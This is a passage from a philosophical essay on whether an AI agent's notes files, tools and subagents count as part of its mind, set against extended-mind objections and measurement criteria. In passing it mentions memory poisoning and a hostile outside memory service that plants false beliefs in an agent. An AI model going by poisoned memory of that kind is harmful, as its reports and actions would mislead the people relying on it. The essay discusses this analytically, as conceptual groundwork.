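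The main agent and the subagent may run on the same weights, so whether they are two thinkers depends on what we take the core to be. If the core is the bare model, one model is working on two different texts, and there is no social interaction. If the core is the model with its context, there are two agents, because each has its own context window.

Clark and Chalmers suggest that some social activity may be more like thought than communication or action. Asking a subagent for the rounding rule could fit that description, but asking it to correct the two old reports in the firm's database would not. Similarly, a secretary who books a flight is not doing her employer's thinking.

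## Do the objections to the extended mind hold for AI agents?

The comparison with Otto supports counting the repair agent's notes file as part of its mind only if Clark and Chalmers are right about Otto. Many philosophers think they are wrong, and if Otto's notebook is just a tool, the agent's notes file probably is too. But these philosophers were writing about people, who have skin, brains and a kind of memory that psychologists have studied for over a century. Some of their objections are weaker when applied to a language model, and at least one is stronger.

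### Connected to a thinker or part of one

In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Adams and Aizawa argue that a causal connection to a thinker, however close, doesn't make a thing part of the thinking. They open with a joke that, on Clark's view, a pencil thought that 2 + 2 = 4 because it was coupled to a mathematician. As an analogy, nerve cells make a muscle contract, but they are not part of the muscle. Adams and Aizawa call the step from "coupled to" to "part of" the coupling-constitution fallacy. They hold that whether a process is cognitive depends on its nature, so anyone who wants to extend the mind first needs a theory of what makes a process cognitive. They admit that psychology has no established theory of this kind.

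*The Library Theorem* proves that an index saves reading, and from this it concludes that the file system partly constitutes the agent's reasoning capacity. Adams and Aizawa object to this step. They could accept the whole proof and reply that it only measures how much the file system helps. The paper also requires that the agent consult the store and treat it as authoritative, but this only makes the coupling tighter, and Adams and Aizawa deny that any amount of coupling is enough to make the file system part of the agent's reasoning.

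Clark (2010), in *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind*, replies with a joke of his own, in which a neuron in a monkey's visual cortex thinks that there is a spiral because it is coupled to the monkey. It is absurd to suppose that a single neuron thinks, but it can still be part of the monkey's thinking. Likewise, nobody claims that the notebook thinks. Clark asks what makes something part of a larger system that thinks, and answers that it is the kind of coupling that the coupling conditions describe. He adds that his opponents need coupling too, because even if a thing has the right nature to be part of a mind, its nature doesn't determine which mind, if any, it belongs to.

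Piredda (2017), in *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy*, accepts the step from coupling to constitution and denies that it is a fallacy. She argues that causal connections are the best guide to where a cognitive system ends, unless we assume that the mind stops at the skin. For example, a nerve and a muscle belong to the same neuromuscular system, although neither is part of the other. Assuming that the mind stops at the skin would rule out extending it through any amount of coupling, but the two sides disagree about that assumption.

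Clark's remark about which mind a part belongs to fits AI agents even better than it fits monkeys. A neuron belongs to one monkey for life, whereas one set of weights can serve thousands of customers at once. The weights are part of the repair agent only because the harness sends them the agent's text and acts on their output, which is a form of coupling. Unless the agent is only the bare model, anyone who counts the model as part of the agent already relies on coupling, and cannot object in principle to counting the notes file as part of the agent on the same basis. The objection is therefore weaker for agents than for people.

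Adams and Aizawa are still right that connection alone is not enough. On the second day, the repair agent repeatedly reads, edits and runs the firm's bookkeeping program. The program is at least as tightly connected to the model as the notes file is, but it is what the agent is working on. Clark can exclude the program because the agent doesn't trust its totals, but that answer would not work for an agent adding a feature to a program it had good reason to trust.

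### Borrowed meaning

Adams and Aizawa offer a partial theory of what makes a process cognitive. They propose that thinking must involve non-derived content, which is meaning that does not depend on people's conventions. They hold that a thought about a tree needs no agreement among people to be about a tree, whereas a white flag means surrender because people treat it that way. The words in Otto's notebook have only derived content, so on this theory the notebook does no thinking. Adams and Aizawa make a similar point about Tetris, saying that the shapes on the screen are the blocks to be rotated, not representations of them.

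The repair agent's notes are in English, so their content is derived too. This separates the notes from the model only if the content of the model's activations is not derived. Activations are the numbers the network computes as it processes text. They result from training on human writing, so their content might be derived as well.

Suppose the content of the agent's activations is derived from people, as is the content of the sentence "round once per invoice" in its file. Adams and Aizawa could not then use derived content to put the activations that represent this rule inside the mind and the file outside it. But their condition would exclude both. If thinking requires non-derived content and the agent has none, the agent has no mind for the file to extend. This would leave only the claim that a computation can run partly outside the model.

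Now suppose the activations have content of their own. Adams and Aizawa offer an argument for this, although they were writing about people. Clark pointed out that someone can reason about sets by picturing overlapping circles, whose meaning comes from convention. They reply that the convention explains how the person came to have the image, but not what gives it meaning. Nobody would picture cars if cars had never been invented, yet no convention makes a mental picture of a car mean a car. By the same reasoning, a model's dependence on human text would explain how it came to have its activations, but not what gives them their content.

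They also argue that people can only give something meaning by agreement if they can pick it out. A community can agree that a yellow flag means surrender, but it cannot pick out a group of neurons and agree on what their firing means. Engineers can pick out a model's activations, and probes like those of Slocum and colleagues can detect some of what the activations represent, but the engineers are discovering these meanings rather than agreeing on them.

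On this second branch, the contrast between the activations and the notes file stands. Clark replies that a thinking system may need some states with non-derived content, but not every part of it must have such content. He imagines Martians whose brains store pictures of text that they can later recall and read. We would count the pictures as part of a Martian's memory, even though the writing in them has its meaning only by convention. Otto's notebook differs in being outside his head.

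A language model with its context is much like these Martians, because it has to read its own stored text to use it. If derived content could not be part of a mind, the agent's mind would include only the bare model, without its notes or its reasoning from a minute ago. Anyone who counts the context window as part of the agent therefore needs a different reason to exclude its files. This makes the objection weaker against an agent's files than against Otto's notebook, even if the model's activations do have content of their own.

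Which branch is right depends on what gives any state its meaning, and philosophers disagree about this. Piredda doubts that the distinction between derived and non-derived content is clear enough to use. She cites Daniel Dennett's example of robots whose inner states could have meanings for them that their makers don't know.

Adams and Aizawa's other requirement concerns how a process works. The brain processes information differently from DVD players and digital cameras, which also differ from one another. They argue that the brain may be a natural kind, a category that exists in nature, while people with their tools form a jumble that no single science could explain. A language model is an artifact too, so this argument gives it no special status. One could still distinguish a neural network, which processes information, from a text file, which doesn't. But a subagent running on the same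 weights works exactly as the main model does and has the same kind of content, so it would pass both tests. To decide whether the subagent's thinking was also the main agent's, one would have to look at the coupling between the two models.

### What human memory does and notebooks don't

In *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition*, Rupert (2004) defends the embedded view, which holds that our surroundings can make thinking easier without being part of the mind. For example, someone alone in a room with his best friend can find her by looking for the only thing that moves, so he doesn't need a detailed mental picture of the room. Rupert treats the embedded and extended views as rival explanations of the same facts. He argues that if the extended view explains nothing more, we should prefer the embedded view because it changes less of what we already believe.

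Rupert also argues that human memory follows patterns that notebooks don't. In one kind of experiment, people learn that John is married to Sally, and are later told that he has divorced her and married Mary. They learn the new pair more slowly than they would with new names, because the old pair interferes. In another, people remember the pair "cow" and "ball" better if they make up a sentence that links the words than if they read one. Someone who writes the pairs in a notebook shows neither effect, and "learns" the whole list at the first attempt. One could define memory broadly enough to include notebooks, but Rupert thinks such a loose category would explain very little.

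The context window does show interference. In *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, Chattaraj and Raj (2026) gave 39 language models a list that assigned values to 46 categories, such as "visual art: impressionism", and then repeatedly changed the values. Each model then had to give either the first or the latest value for each category. With three values per category, the models answered both questions correctly about 94 per cent of the time. With 300, they gave the correct first value 25 per cent of the time and the correct latest value only 3 per cent of the time.

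Every model had more trouble with the latest value. In people, new information usually disrupts old information more than the reverse, though this depends on the task. The difference varied greatly between models, and Claude 4.5 Opus did almost equally well on both questions, so newer models may have less of this problem. Instructions don't seem to solve it. *Unable to Forget* (2025) reports that telling models to forget earlier values, or to focus on the latest ones, helped only marginally.

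| Pattern in human memory | Weights | Context window | Notes file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning often takes repetition | Yes, in training | No | No |
| Old and new information interfere | Yes, in training | Yes | Only if the old entry stays |
| People remember what they made up themselves better | Cannot arise while the agent works | No reason to expect it | No |

The weights show interference when further training erodes what a model learned earlier, but they don't change while the agent works. The last row follows because, given the same preceding text, a language model processes a sentence the same way whether it wrote the sentence or somebody else supplied it.

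Rupert's patterns therefore don't give a single boundary between what is inside an agent and what is outside it. The context window resembles human memory in showing interference, but it resembles a notebook in how quickly it takes in a list. If memory had to follow human patterns, it would be doubtful whether the context window counted as memory. Piredda objects that Rupert, like Adams and Aizawa, relies too much on what is typical of people, and that an animal with a different kind of memory would still have a memory. By the same reasoning, a language model's context seems to count as memory too.

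Rupert could restate the argument without the human standard, since the context window and the notes file differ from each other. He stresses that people can't avoid interference inside the head but can avoid it on paper. An agent can avoid it in a file too, by replacing an old value with the new one. But if the agent logs every change and rereads the whole log, all the old values enter the context window and can interfere again. So how much the two stores differ depends partly on how the agent keeps its notes.

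Another of Rupert's examples hardly applies to agents. He points out that a person would ruin a conversation by leafing through a written record of it before every reply. But an agent's harness can search such a record and add the relevant lines to the model's input in a fraction of a second.

His argument from economy is almost as strong for agents as for people, unlike the argument from human memory, which is weaker. Psychology already treats the human organism as its unit, so keeping that unit is the conservative choice for people. An agent has several parts that could count as its core, with no obvious default, so the embedded view loses some of its advantage. But that view can still account for what experiments on agents' memory have found. Even Khan and Lipizzi, who favour the extended view, say that their measurements hold if a reader rejects it.

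### Giving the agent the whole web

Rupert also thinks the thesis attributes too many beliefs to people. Otto can call directory assistance whenever he needs a telephone number, and he believes whatever the operator tells him. By the first three coupling conditions, he already has a true belief about the phone number of everyone in the directory, which is absurd.

The repair agent might also have a web search tool and an instruction to use it whenever it needs a fact. Clark and Chalmers thought the Internet would be part of a person's mind only if that person were "unusually computer-reliant, facile with the technology, and trusting". That is a fair description of many AI agents. If the web meets their conditions, the repair agent believes what is on billions of pages it has never read, including pages that contradict one another. Its beliefs change whenever a stranger edits one of those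 pages, and it shares nearly all its beliefs with every other agent that uses the same search engine.

The fourth condition would keep the web out, because the agent never accepted most of those pages. But Rupert argues that if an outside record counts as a belief only after an inner process has approved it, the inner process has a special authority, and it becomes more natural to call the record a tool. For the repair agent, the approval would happen in the model and its context. A defender can accept this and still insist that the notes are part of the agent, but this weakens the case for preferring the extended view.

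Piredda suggests two other limits. The coupling must be reliable, and the thinker must have produced the outside thing and then use it as input. The second limit suits agents well because it includes the agent's notes and chain of thought but excludes most of the web. Rupert anticipates a difficulty with such limits, since a person can create an enormous database with a single keystroke. Agents do this routinely. The repair agent could copy all 5,000 pages of documentation into its notes folder with one command, and the folder would then be its own product, though only in a very weak sense. Requiring the agent to have understood the pages would exclude them, but it would also restore the model's special authority.

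In *The Narrow Mind*, Gertler proposes a more drastic solution. She agrees with Clark and Chalmers that the entries in Otto's notebook have the same status as the standing beliefs in his brain. But she finds the conclusion that the notebook is part of his mind too implausible to accept, so she excludes both the entries and the standing beliefs from his mind. In her view, only occurrent states, those active at the moment, are mental in the full sense.

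One of Gertler's reasons is that the notebook affects what Otto does only by changing what he occurrently believes. If Twin Otto misread "51st" as "53rd", he would walk to 53rd Street. The same seems true of the two copies of the repair agent. If they had identical context windows, they would act alike, apart from chance, whatever was in their files. But in the security-alert experiment, the guard searched the store and blocked repeated investigations, so a stored entry changed what happened without the model first reading it. If the harness is part of the core, a standing state directly affected the agent's behaviour, which Gertler doubts can happen.

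Her second reason is the case of Elsa, who once let a demon manage her beliefs because she thought the demon was virtuous. It now makes her believe whatever it likes. The demon meets all four conditions, at least if the fourth is read generously, so under the thesis it is part of Elsa's mind. Yet when Elsa wonders whether a demon controls her thoughts, she is surely wondering about something outside herself. A company that lets an outside service manage its agent's memory takes a similar risk. If the service became hostile, it would still meet the conditions for being part of the agent it was deceiving. This is awkward for the thesis but not decisive, because something inside a person, such as a brain disease, can also give them false beliefs.

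Gertler's third case is a notebook that Otto shares with his twin Ingo, who also has Alzheimer's disease. Neither can tell who wrote which entry, and each trusts them all. If the entries are beliefs, the twins share some of the very same beliefs, and neither has special access to his own. Several agents can share a folder in the same way. But copies of an agent also share their weights, and engineers can inspect the context window and activations as well as the files. Sharing and outside access therefore don't distinguish an agent's files from its internals, so this part of Gertler's argument is weaker for agents.

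On Gertler's own view, the repair agent's mind includes only what the model is processing now. This excludes the weights as well as the notes, and overnight, when nothing is running, the agent has no mind in the full sense. Clark and Chalmers object that such a self would have no continuity. Gertler answers that the cars from one factory form a unified group even though the factory isn't a car. In the same way, the weights, harness and notes could be the lasting source of the agent's thoughts without being part of its mind. This view fits an agent that stops completely between sessions rather well, but it means the agent knows Python only in a secondary sense when it isn't using it.

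The objection that the thesis counts too much as part of the mind gains more force than any other when applied to AI agents. Few people trust and consult the Internet as Otto does his notebook, but a developer can make an agent do so with a search tool and a line of instructions.

### Tools that do what the model does badly

The philosophers John Sutton and Richard Menary developed a later version of the thesis that doesn't require outside tools to resemble anything in the head. In their version, tools contribute to thinking because they can do things that the brain does badly. Writing, for example, stays as it is until someone changes it, and people can rearrange it, check it and pass it on. The differences Rupert found between notebooks and memory therefore don't count against treating a notebook as part of the mind, because they are the reason for using one.

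The review *Externalization in LLM Agents* offers a counterpart for AI agents. It identifies three things that a language model does badly on its own and describes what developers put outside the model to make up for each. Its point that memory stores replace recall with recognition comes from the cognitive scientist Donald Norman, who argued that a good tool changes the task.

| Weakness of the model alone | What developers add | How the task changes |
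|---|---|---|
| Continuing work across sessions | Memory stores | The model recognises facts it would otherwise have to recall |
| Carrying out long procedures consistently | Skills, which are reusable written procedures | The model follows and combines known steps instead of inventing them |
| Working reliably with tools and other agents | Protocols, which are fixed formats for requests and replies | The model fills in a set form instead of improvising |

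A skill for the repair agent could explain how to correct an old tax report. It would list the steps in order, include what to try if the totals still disagreed, and require a test on a copy before any change to the live database. The model's training may already cover all of this, but without the skill it would have to work out the procedure each time and might leave out a step.

The interference results show why such a division of labour makes sense. After 300 changes, the models almost never gave the latest value, whereas a file that keeps only the latest value contains no earlier ones to confuse it with. The review, citing Kirsh's work on how people reorganise their surroundings to think better, describes a general pattern in which the harness preserves information, updates it and selects what is relevant, and the model interprets it. This only works if the harness does these tasks well.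 Outdated entries mislead the model, overly general ones omit details it needs, and overly detailed ones fill the context window with noise.

The later version of the extended mind thesis answers Rupert's argument from human memory and gives us a reason to reject Adams and Aizawa's demand that internal and external processes work alike. It is a much weaker reply to their first objection. A saw does what a carpenter's hands do badly, but nobody concludes that it is part of her body. Defenders of the embedded view can likewise describe the same division of labour as a model thinking with the help of a file.

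Dropping the requirement that external processes resemble internal ones also makes the problem of excess worse. The parity principle at least limits the extended mind to processes that would count as thinking if they happened inside a head. Without that limit, another is needed, because both the web and the power station supply a great deal that a model lacks. Menary's emphasis on how people learn to think with their tools may help, since training can likewise change how a model reasons when it has Python. This would easily exclude the power station, but the web is harder to exclude because developers can train models to search it.

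The review borrows from Clark and Chalmers the idea that the boundary between an agent and its environment is a design choice that affects performance. It leaves open what belongs to the mind and explicitly sets aside their stronger claims, so an engineer can accept every recommendation in it and still hold the embedded view.

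## Can the boundary be found by measurement?

Philosophers have argued about Otto's notebook since 1998, and both sides can usually accept the same experimental results. Some researchers have therefore tried to define an agent's boundary, or the part of its memory that lies outside that boundary, precisely enough to measure. Several of them study reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Their theory divides the world into an agent, which chooses actions, and an environment, which responds to them, so they have to decide where the agent ends and the environment begins.

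### Traces in the surroundings

Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026) make the fullest attempt in *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, where they ask when an agent's environment serves as its memory. They define an artifact as an observation that guarantees the agent made a particular, different observation earlier. In their example, Alice folds down the corner of a page when she stops reading and unfolds it when she returns to the book. If she finds a folded page, she can be certain she has already seen it unfolded, and she doesn't have to remember the page number.

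Their Artifact Reduction Theorem shows what such a trace saves. Take a history *H* of what an agent has observed and done, which includes an artifact and the earlier observation *E* that it guarantees. Let *H*′ be the same history without *E*, and let *O* be the agent's next observation. The mutual information I(*O*; *H*) measures how much someone who knows *H* can tell about *O*. According to the theorem, I(*O*; *H*) = I(*O*; *H*′), so the shorter history predicts the next observation just as well. The proof splits the information in the full history into two parts:

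I(*O*; *H*) = I(*O*; *H*′) + I(*O*; *E* | *H*′)

The last term is what *E* adds for someone who already knows *H*′. It is zero because *H*′ still contains the artifact, from which one can infer *E*. If a history contains several artifacts that guarantee different observations, the agent can drop one observation for each artifact.

The proof requires the artifact to establish what the agent saw at a particular moment, whereas a real folded page would show Alice only that she had been there, not when. But the definition is also too broad. Every session of the repair agent starts with the same standing instructions, so any later tool output guarantees that the agent has read them. The definition therefore makes the result of a tax calculation an artifact of the instructions, though nobody would call it a memory of them. Only an experiment can show whether a trace functions as a memory.

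### Small learners with traces, large ones without

Martin and colleagues compare learners of the same design that differ in capacity, meaning the number of weights they can adjust. A smaller learner works where it can see a trace, and a larger one works in the same place without the trace. If the smaller learner earns at least as much reward, the researchers conclude that it has externalised memory. The difference in capacity is an upper limit on how much memory it has externalised.

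The learners searched a simulated grid of 13 × 13 cells for a goal they couldn't see. Each time they reached it, they earned one point and went back to the start. The cells differed only in faint patterns of scattered pixels. The simplest learners had one weight per visible pixel for each of the four directions. They added up the weights of the marked pixels, usually moved in the direction with the highest total, and kept no record of earlier steps. A learner with 16 weights per direction saw the 4 × 4 pixels around its position, while one with 576 saw 24 × 24. The table shows average points over 30 runs, each with different random starting weights.

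| Added to the grid | 16 weights | 64 weights | 256 weights | 400 weights | 576 weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 184 | 1,921 | 6,842 | 6,434 | 7,784 |
| Shortest path to the goal | 6,467 | 6,969 | 9,697 | 9,272 | 9,514 |
| Path eight steps too long | 553 | 2,655 | 8,896 | 8,874 | 9,258 |
| Random path | 146 | 3,900 | 8,292 | 8,102 | 9,005 |
| Landmarks | 193 | 2,368 | 7,657 | 7,475 | 8,509 |
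| The learner's own fading trail | 250 | 2,029 | 7,599 | 7,639 | 8,085 |

When the shortest path was visible, the learner with 16 weights scored more than three times as high as the unaided learner with 64. By this test, the path replaced up to 48 weights per direction.

The path was probably not a memory, because the experimenters drew it before the learner took its first step. It guided the learner as a stranger's chalk arrows would guide someone through a maze, without recording where the learner had been. Martin and colleagues acknowledge that the learner could read the fixed paths but not change them, although the accounts of external memory they draw on require memories to be changeable. They suggest that reading may be more fundamental than writing, but one could equally conclude that the fixed paths were not memories.

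A learner with 256 weights beat the unaided learner with 400 when it could see either a random path or landmarks, which were shapes such as circles and triangles. This helps to rule out the idea that learners simply followed a line to the goal. But the landmarks don't record anything the learner did, so it's more likely that the added shapes made the cells easier to tell apart. With 16 weights, the random path and the landmarks made almost no difference, so the experiment's most striking result depended on showing the learner the route to the goal.

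The fading trail is the only one of these that is a memory in the ordinary sense, since the learner's own movements produced it. The learner with a trail and 256 weights passed the test by scoring 7,599, against 6,434 for the unaided learner with 400 weights. However, the larger learner was unusually easy to beat, because it scored lower than the unaided learner with 256 weights. The trail's advantage over an unaided learner of the same size was 757 points, about 1.4 times the standard error of the difference, which is too little to meet the 5 per cent significance level that Martin and colleagues use. The evidence that landmarks help has the same weakness, but the evidence for the random path is stronger.

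The smaller learners also saw less of the grid, so they lacked information as well as capacity. Martin and colleagues' neural networks did not have this problem, because they all saw the full 24 × 24 pixels. The shortest path helped networks of every size. But without a path, the three-layer networks did worse than two-layer networks of the same width, so there too a larger learner could be easy to beat.

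A similar test of the repair agent would compare a small model that has the notes file with a larger model that doesn't. The small model might well do better on the second day. It might also do better if it had the interpreter or the documentation instead, and the shortest path shows that a resource can pass this kind of test without recording anything the agent did. The test therefore measures how far an external resource can replace internal capacity. A supporter of the embedded view can accept that it does so without counting the resource as part of the agent.

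### What the agent can change at will

Reinforcement learning also has a simpler rule based on control, which is that anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily is outside it. This usually puts the boundary inside a robot's casing or a person's skin. Motors and sensors belong to the environment, and so do muscles and bones, because the decision-maker can send them commands but cannot make them do whatever it likes. Understanding something does not make it part of the agent, so a Rubik's cube is outside even for someone who understands it completely. The calculation of the reward is also outside, even if it happens within the robot, because it defines the robot's task.

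The rule gives an odd result for the repair agent. The model can write anything in the notes file but cannot change its own weights while it works, so the rule, taken literally, puts the file inside the agent and the weights outside. One could reply that the rule applies only to things the agent acts on, and that the weights do the acting. But even then, the rule would make the firm's bookkeeping program as much a part of the agent as its notes, because the agent can rewrite every line of it.

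Control can also change. Gupta (2024), in *The Agent-Environment Boundary*, suggests that the distinction between actions and observations can shift as an agent gains control over its environment and understands it better. With software, the shift can be sudden. If an administrator makes the notes folder read-only, the folder is then outside the agent under the rule, even though its notes haven't changed.

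### Testing a part from both directions

Neuroscientists have a similar problem when they want to know which cells take part in a task. The philosopher Carl Craver turned their practice into a criterion called mutual manipulability, and Kaplan (2012), in *How to demarcate the boundaries of cognition*, proposed using it to find where cognition ends. Applying it takes two kinds of experiment. In a bottom-up experiment, the researcher changes the suspected part and checks whether the whole performs differently. In a top-down experiment, the researcher sets the whole to work and checks whether the part changes. If both changes occur, the part is a component of the mechanism.

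One of Kaplan's examples is the sense of touch in monkeys. In a top-down experiment in the 1960s, researchers vibrated monkeys' skin 5 to 50 times a second and found brain cells that fired in time with the vibration. In 1998, another group trained monkeys to judge which of two vibrations was faster, then replaced one vibration with electrical pulses sent directly to these cells. The monkeys did as well as before, which was bottom-up evidence that the cells contribute to the judgement.

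Either kind of experiment alone would count too many things as parts of a system. Blood flow to a brain region rises when the cells there are active, but the rise does not affect what the cells do, so only the top-down experiment succeeds. A toaster stops working if the generator powering it does, but making toast has hardly any effect on the generator, so only the bottom-up experiment succeeds. Kaplan agrees with Adams and Aizawa that a strong causal connection isn't enough to make something a part, but unlike them, he doesn't require a theory of what makes a process cognitive.

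Things outside the body can meet the criterion. In *Defending the use of the mutual manipulability criterion in the extended cognition debate*, Gillett, Whyte and colleagues (2022) apply it to fish, which can swim more efficiently by using swirls of water, including those their own tails produce. Researchers who filmed fish found that different species shape their swirls differently. Others put fish among artificial swirls and found that the fish used their muscles less. Gillett and colleagues therefore regard the swirls as part of the mechanism by which fish swim.

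Critics object that nobody can act on a whole without also acting directly on its parts, so a top-down experiment cannot show that a change in the whole caused a change in the part. Gillett and colleagues reply that this takes "the whole" too literally, since no real experiment changes every part of a system at once. In practice, the researcher starts a task and watches the part. An engineer can easily do this with the repair agent by giving it the bookkeeping job and checking whether the notes file changes.

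Gillett and colleagues also require the thing being tested to already be a part of the system in space and time, a condition that Kaplan's original version left out. They deny that this assumes the answer, because a system can have many parts that aren't components of the mechanism. Still, this requirement causes more trouble for the agent, because an engineer who wants to test the notes file has to start with a system large enough to include it, and someone who takes the model with its context to be the whole agent would object to that first step.

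*From mutual manipulation to cognitive extension* offers a different defence, treating mutual manipulability as a case of continuous reciprocal causation, in which two things keep affecting each other. It argues that causes in such a system can also be components. If so, the coupling-constitution objection would be much weaker for these systems. It is less clear that the repair agent is one of them, because the model and the file affect each other in turns, and neither affects the other overnight.

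### Blankets inside blankets

In a network of variables joined by arrows from causes to effects, a Markov blanket is a set of variables that surrounds a group of variables and separates it from the rest. Once someone knows the state of the blanket, learning more about the variables outside it doesn't help to predict those inside, or the other way round. *How to determine the boundaries of the mind* uses Markov blankets to make precise the common-sense view that perception and action form the boundary of the mind.

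For the repair agent, one such blanket consists of the text that enters the context window and the text that the model writes. If an engineer knows every token in the window on the second morning, opening the notes file won't help them predict the model's next token, because the file can affect the model only through the window. If the boundary is drawn at this blanket, the file is outside it.

But the engineer could also draw a blanket around the model, the harness and the notes file together. It would include the user's messages, the search results, and the agent's commands to the bookkeeping program. If a colleague could edit the notes, it would include those edits too. In a causal network, every group of variables has a Markov blanket, even a group that nobody would call an agent. The paper accepts that the boundary of the mind is nested, exists at several scales, and sometimes takes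 in parts of the environment. Blankets are therefore useful for describing a proposed boundary, but they aren't enough to choose between proposals.

### Agents as systems that would adapt

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) define agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions had different effects. They look for agents by changing those effects and seeing whether the behaviour adapts. A rock that is the right size to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it wouldn't grow if the pipe were wider.

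Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy, so 25 per cent of the time it slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and if it chooses left, its chance is 0.3. If an experimenter then puts the cheese on the left nine times in ten and lets the mouse learn this, the mouse will start choosing left. This change identifies its choice as a decision.

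The experimenter can find the mouse's goal in a similar way. The mouse would stop adapting to the ice if its position no longer affected whether it got the cheese, so position matters to it only as a means to the cheese. Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure identifies the correct decisions and goals under certain assumptions, such as that every agent chooses its best option and can learn about each change.

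A thermostat fails the test on its own, because it would behave the same way if the heater began to cool the room. But its designers would have built it differently if heaters cooled rooms, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. They say the same of most programs trained by reinforcement learning, because the training process adapts while the finished program's weights are fixed.

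The repair agent also has fixed weights, but if someone tells it in a sentence that a command now works differently, it will probably change what it does. The notes file can carry this change over to later days. If the agent discovers on the first day that saving a report destroys the old version, it can write this down and copy the old version before saving on the second day. Without the file, the agent would adapt for only one session. The ability to adapt from day to day therefore belongs to the model and the file together.

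The procedure assigns decisions to the same agent if they serve the same goal, so the repair agent's three sessions would all belong to one agent as long as each aimed at correct tax totals. A subagent that pursued exactly this goal would also be part of that agent.

The procedure's result depends on which variables the researcher includes. In a common type of learning system, a "critic" predicts how much reward each action will bring, and an "actor" picks the action that the critic rates most highly. If the researcher models both in detail, the procedure finds two agents with different goals. With fewer variables, it finds one. Kenton and colleagues regard both descriptions as accurate, so there can be more than one right way to draw the boundary. But they reject a third description, in which the critic is an agent and the actor isn't, because it wrongly implies that the system isn't trying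 to influence the world.

### Choosing a frame

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, extend this point to every measurement of agency. They argue that nobody can say whether a system is an agent before making four choices, which together form a frame:

- where the system ends and its surroundings begin
- which variables can count as causes of its actions
- what it takes for the system to have a goal
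- which changes in its behaviour count as adapting

A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could count as having that goal, unless the observer has some principle for excluding such empty goals. On where to draw the boundary, Abel and colleagues cite Clark and Chalmers and the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick. The stick can count as part of what acts and observes, or as something outside it, depending on what the person is doing.

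*On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (Jiang, 2019) gives a mathematical reason to doubt that observation can always find the boundary. If a learning program processes what it sees with a neural network, one can count the whole network as part of the agent, or count only the last few layers and treat the earlier ones as part of the environment. Many learning algorithms behave identically wherever one draws this line, so watching a program that uses one of them would not reveal its true boundary. However, the best reward the agent could expect after each action generally depends on where the line is drawn, as do the conditions under which some theorems about the program hold.

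Abel and colleagues offer a philosophical argument and leave a formal definition of frames and a proof to later work. Physics has rules for converting a speed measured in one frame into the speed in another, but nobody has supplied such rules for agency. Barandiaran and Almendros might also object to the first choice. They require an agent to be the product of its own activity, and a living cell builds its own membrane whatever variables a biologist chooses to study. The repair agent does not build its own boundary, so the claim that its boundary depends on a frame is more secure than the same claim about a cell.

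Abel and colleagues call the choices arbitrary, but they suggest researchers might select frames by how well they predict or explain behaviour. Once an engineer has chosen a frame, the results within it are matters of fact. For example, the engineer can be wrong about whether changing a note will change what the agent does.

### The criteria applied to three tools

| Criterion | Notes file | Interpreter | Document store |
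|---|---|---|---|
| Artifact definition | An artifact only if the notes are reliable and nobody else can write them | Output is not a trace of the agent's past | Not a trace of the agent's past |
| Capacity test | Could pass | Could pass | Could pass |
| Control rule | Inside, while the agent can edit it | Outside | Outside, if read-only |
| Mutual manipulability | Inside | Inside | Outside, unless the search software counts as part of it |
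| Markov blanket | Outside a narrow blanket, inside a wider one | Outside a narrow blanket, inside a wider one | Outside a narrow blanket, inside a wider one |
| Kenton and colleagues' test | Records the agent's decisions and helps it adapt | Does not adapt | Does not adapt |
| Abel and colleagues' frames | Depends on the frame | Depends on the frame | Depends on the frame |

The table leaves aside the trivial sense in which all tool output is an artifact of the standing instructions. The artifact definition is surprisingly strict about the notes. If the agent could misread something, or someone else could write to the file, the note that the program rounds every line doesn't guarantee that the agent saw evidence of this. Memory poisoning breaks the guarantee, and so does an honest mistake like the second copy's note about the documentation. Martin and colleagues accept that many external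 memories don't provide certainty. Mutual manipulability doesn't require the notes to be true. A false note changes what the agent does, and working on the fault changes what is in the file, so both experiments succeed.

The control rule also includes the notes file, but it does so because the model can edit the file. If the harness wrote the notes automatically and the model could not edit them, the control rule would exclude them. They would still be components by mutual manipulability, because they would still change as the agent worked and guide it the next morning.

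The two criteria disagree about the interpreter even when the harness stays the same. Mutual manipulability picks out everything that helps to produce the result, so it counts the interpreter as a component of the mechanism that produces the agent's totals. If an engineer swapped Python for a faulty version that rounded differently, the totals would change, and when the agent has a calculation to do, the interpreter starts running. The control rule picks out whatever makes the choices, and it excludes the interpreter because the model can choose which program to run but not what result that program gives. If the model could make three items at €1.12 come to any total it liked, the interpreter would be no use for checking the tax. The control rule would also exclude much of Inga's brain, since she can't change at will how her visual system works.

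Kenton and colleagues' test gives a narrower answer than mutual manipulability because it identifies decisions, not all the machinery behind them. The agent's choice of what to write in the notes is a decision, since the agent would write something else if its actions had different effects. Python would execute the same code in the same way whatever the consequences for the firm, and the documentation would still contain the same rules, so neither tool makes a decision. The agent's choice to run the code or search the documentation can still be one.

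The documentation passes the capacity test if it lets a small model answer questions about the bookkeeping program that a larger model gets wrong without it. Somebody else worked out its answers, as with the shortest path on the grid. Under mutual manipulability, the bottom-up experiment succeeds because changing the page about rounding would change the repair. The top-down experiment fails if the engineer looks only at the text, which stays the same however often the agent reads it. But the search software becomes active whenever the agent sends a query, so an engineer who treats the text and software as one part would see a change.

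The firm's bookkeeping program, which the control rule could not exclude, also passes both experiments, because changing the program affects what the agent does next and the agent's work changes the program. Critics of mutual manipulability raise cases like this, in which the criterion includes things that nobody would call part of a mind. An engineer can avoid some of these cases by specifying more exactly which ability the experiment tests. If the ability is remembering the rounding rule from one day to the next, the notes file is a component and the bookkeeping program isn't, because changing the program wouldn't affect that memory. If the ability is carrying out the repair, both the file and the program are components.

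## Which boundary should a safety analysis draw?

Someone responsible for an agent's safety usually has a specific task: testing the agent before release, finding out what it plans to do, protecting it from intruders, or stopping it. Each task needs a boundary for its own reason, and that reason determines which parts belong inside the boundary.

### Testing before release

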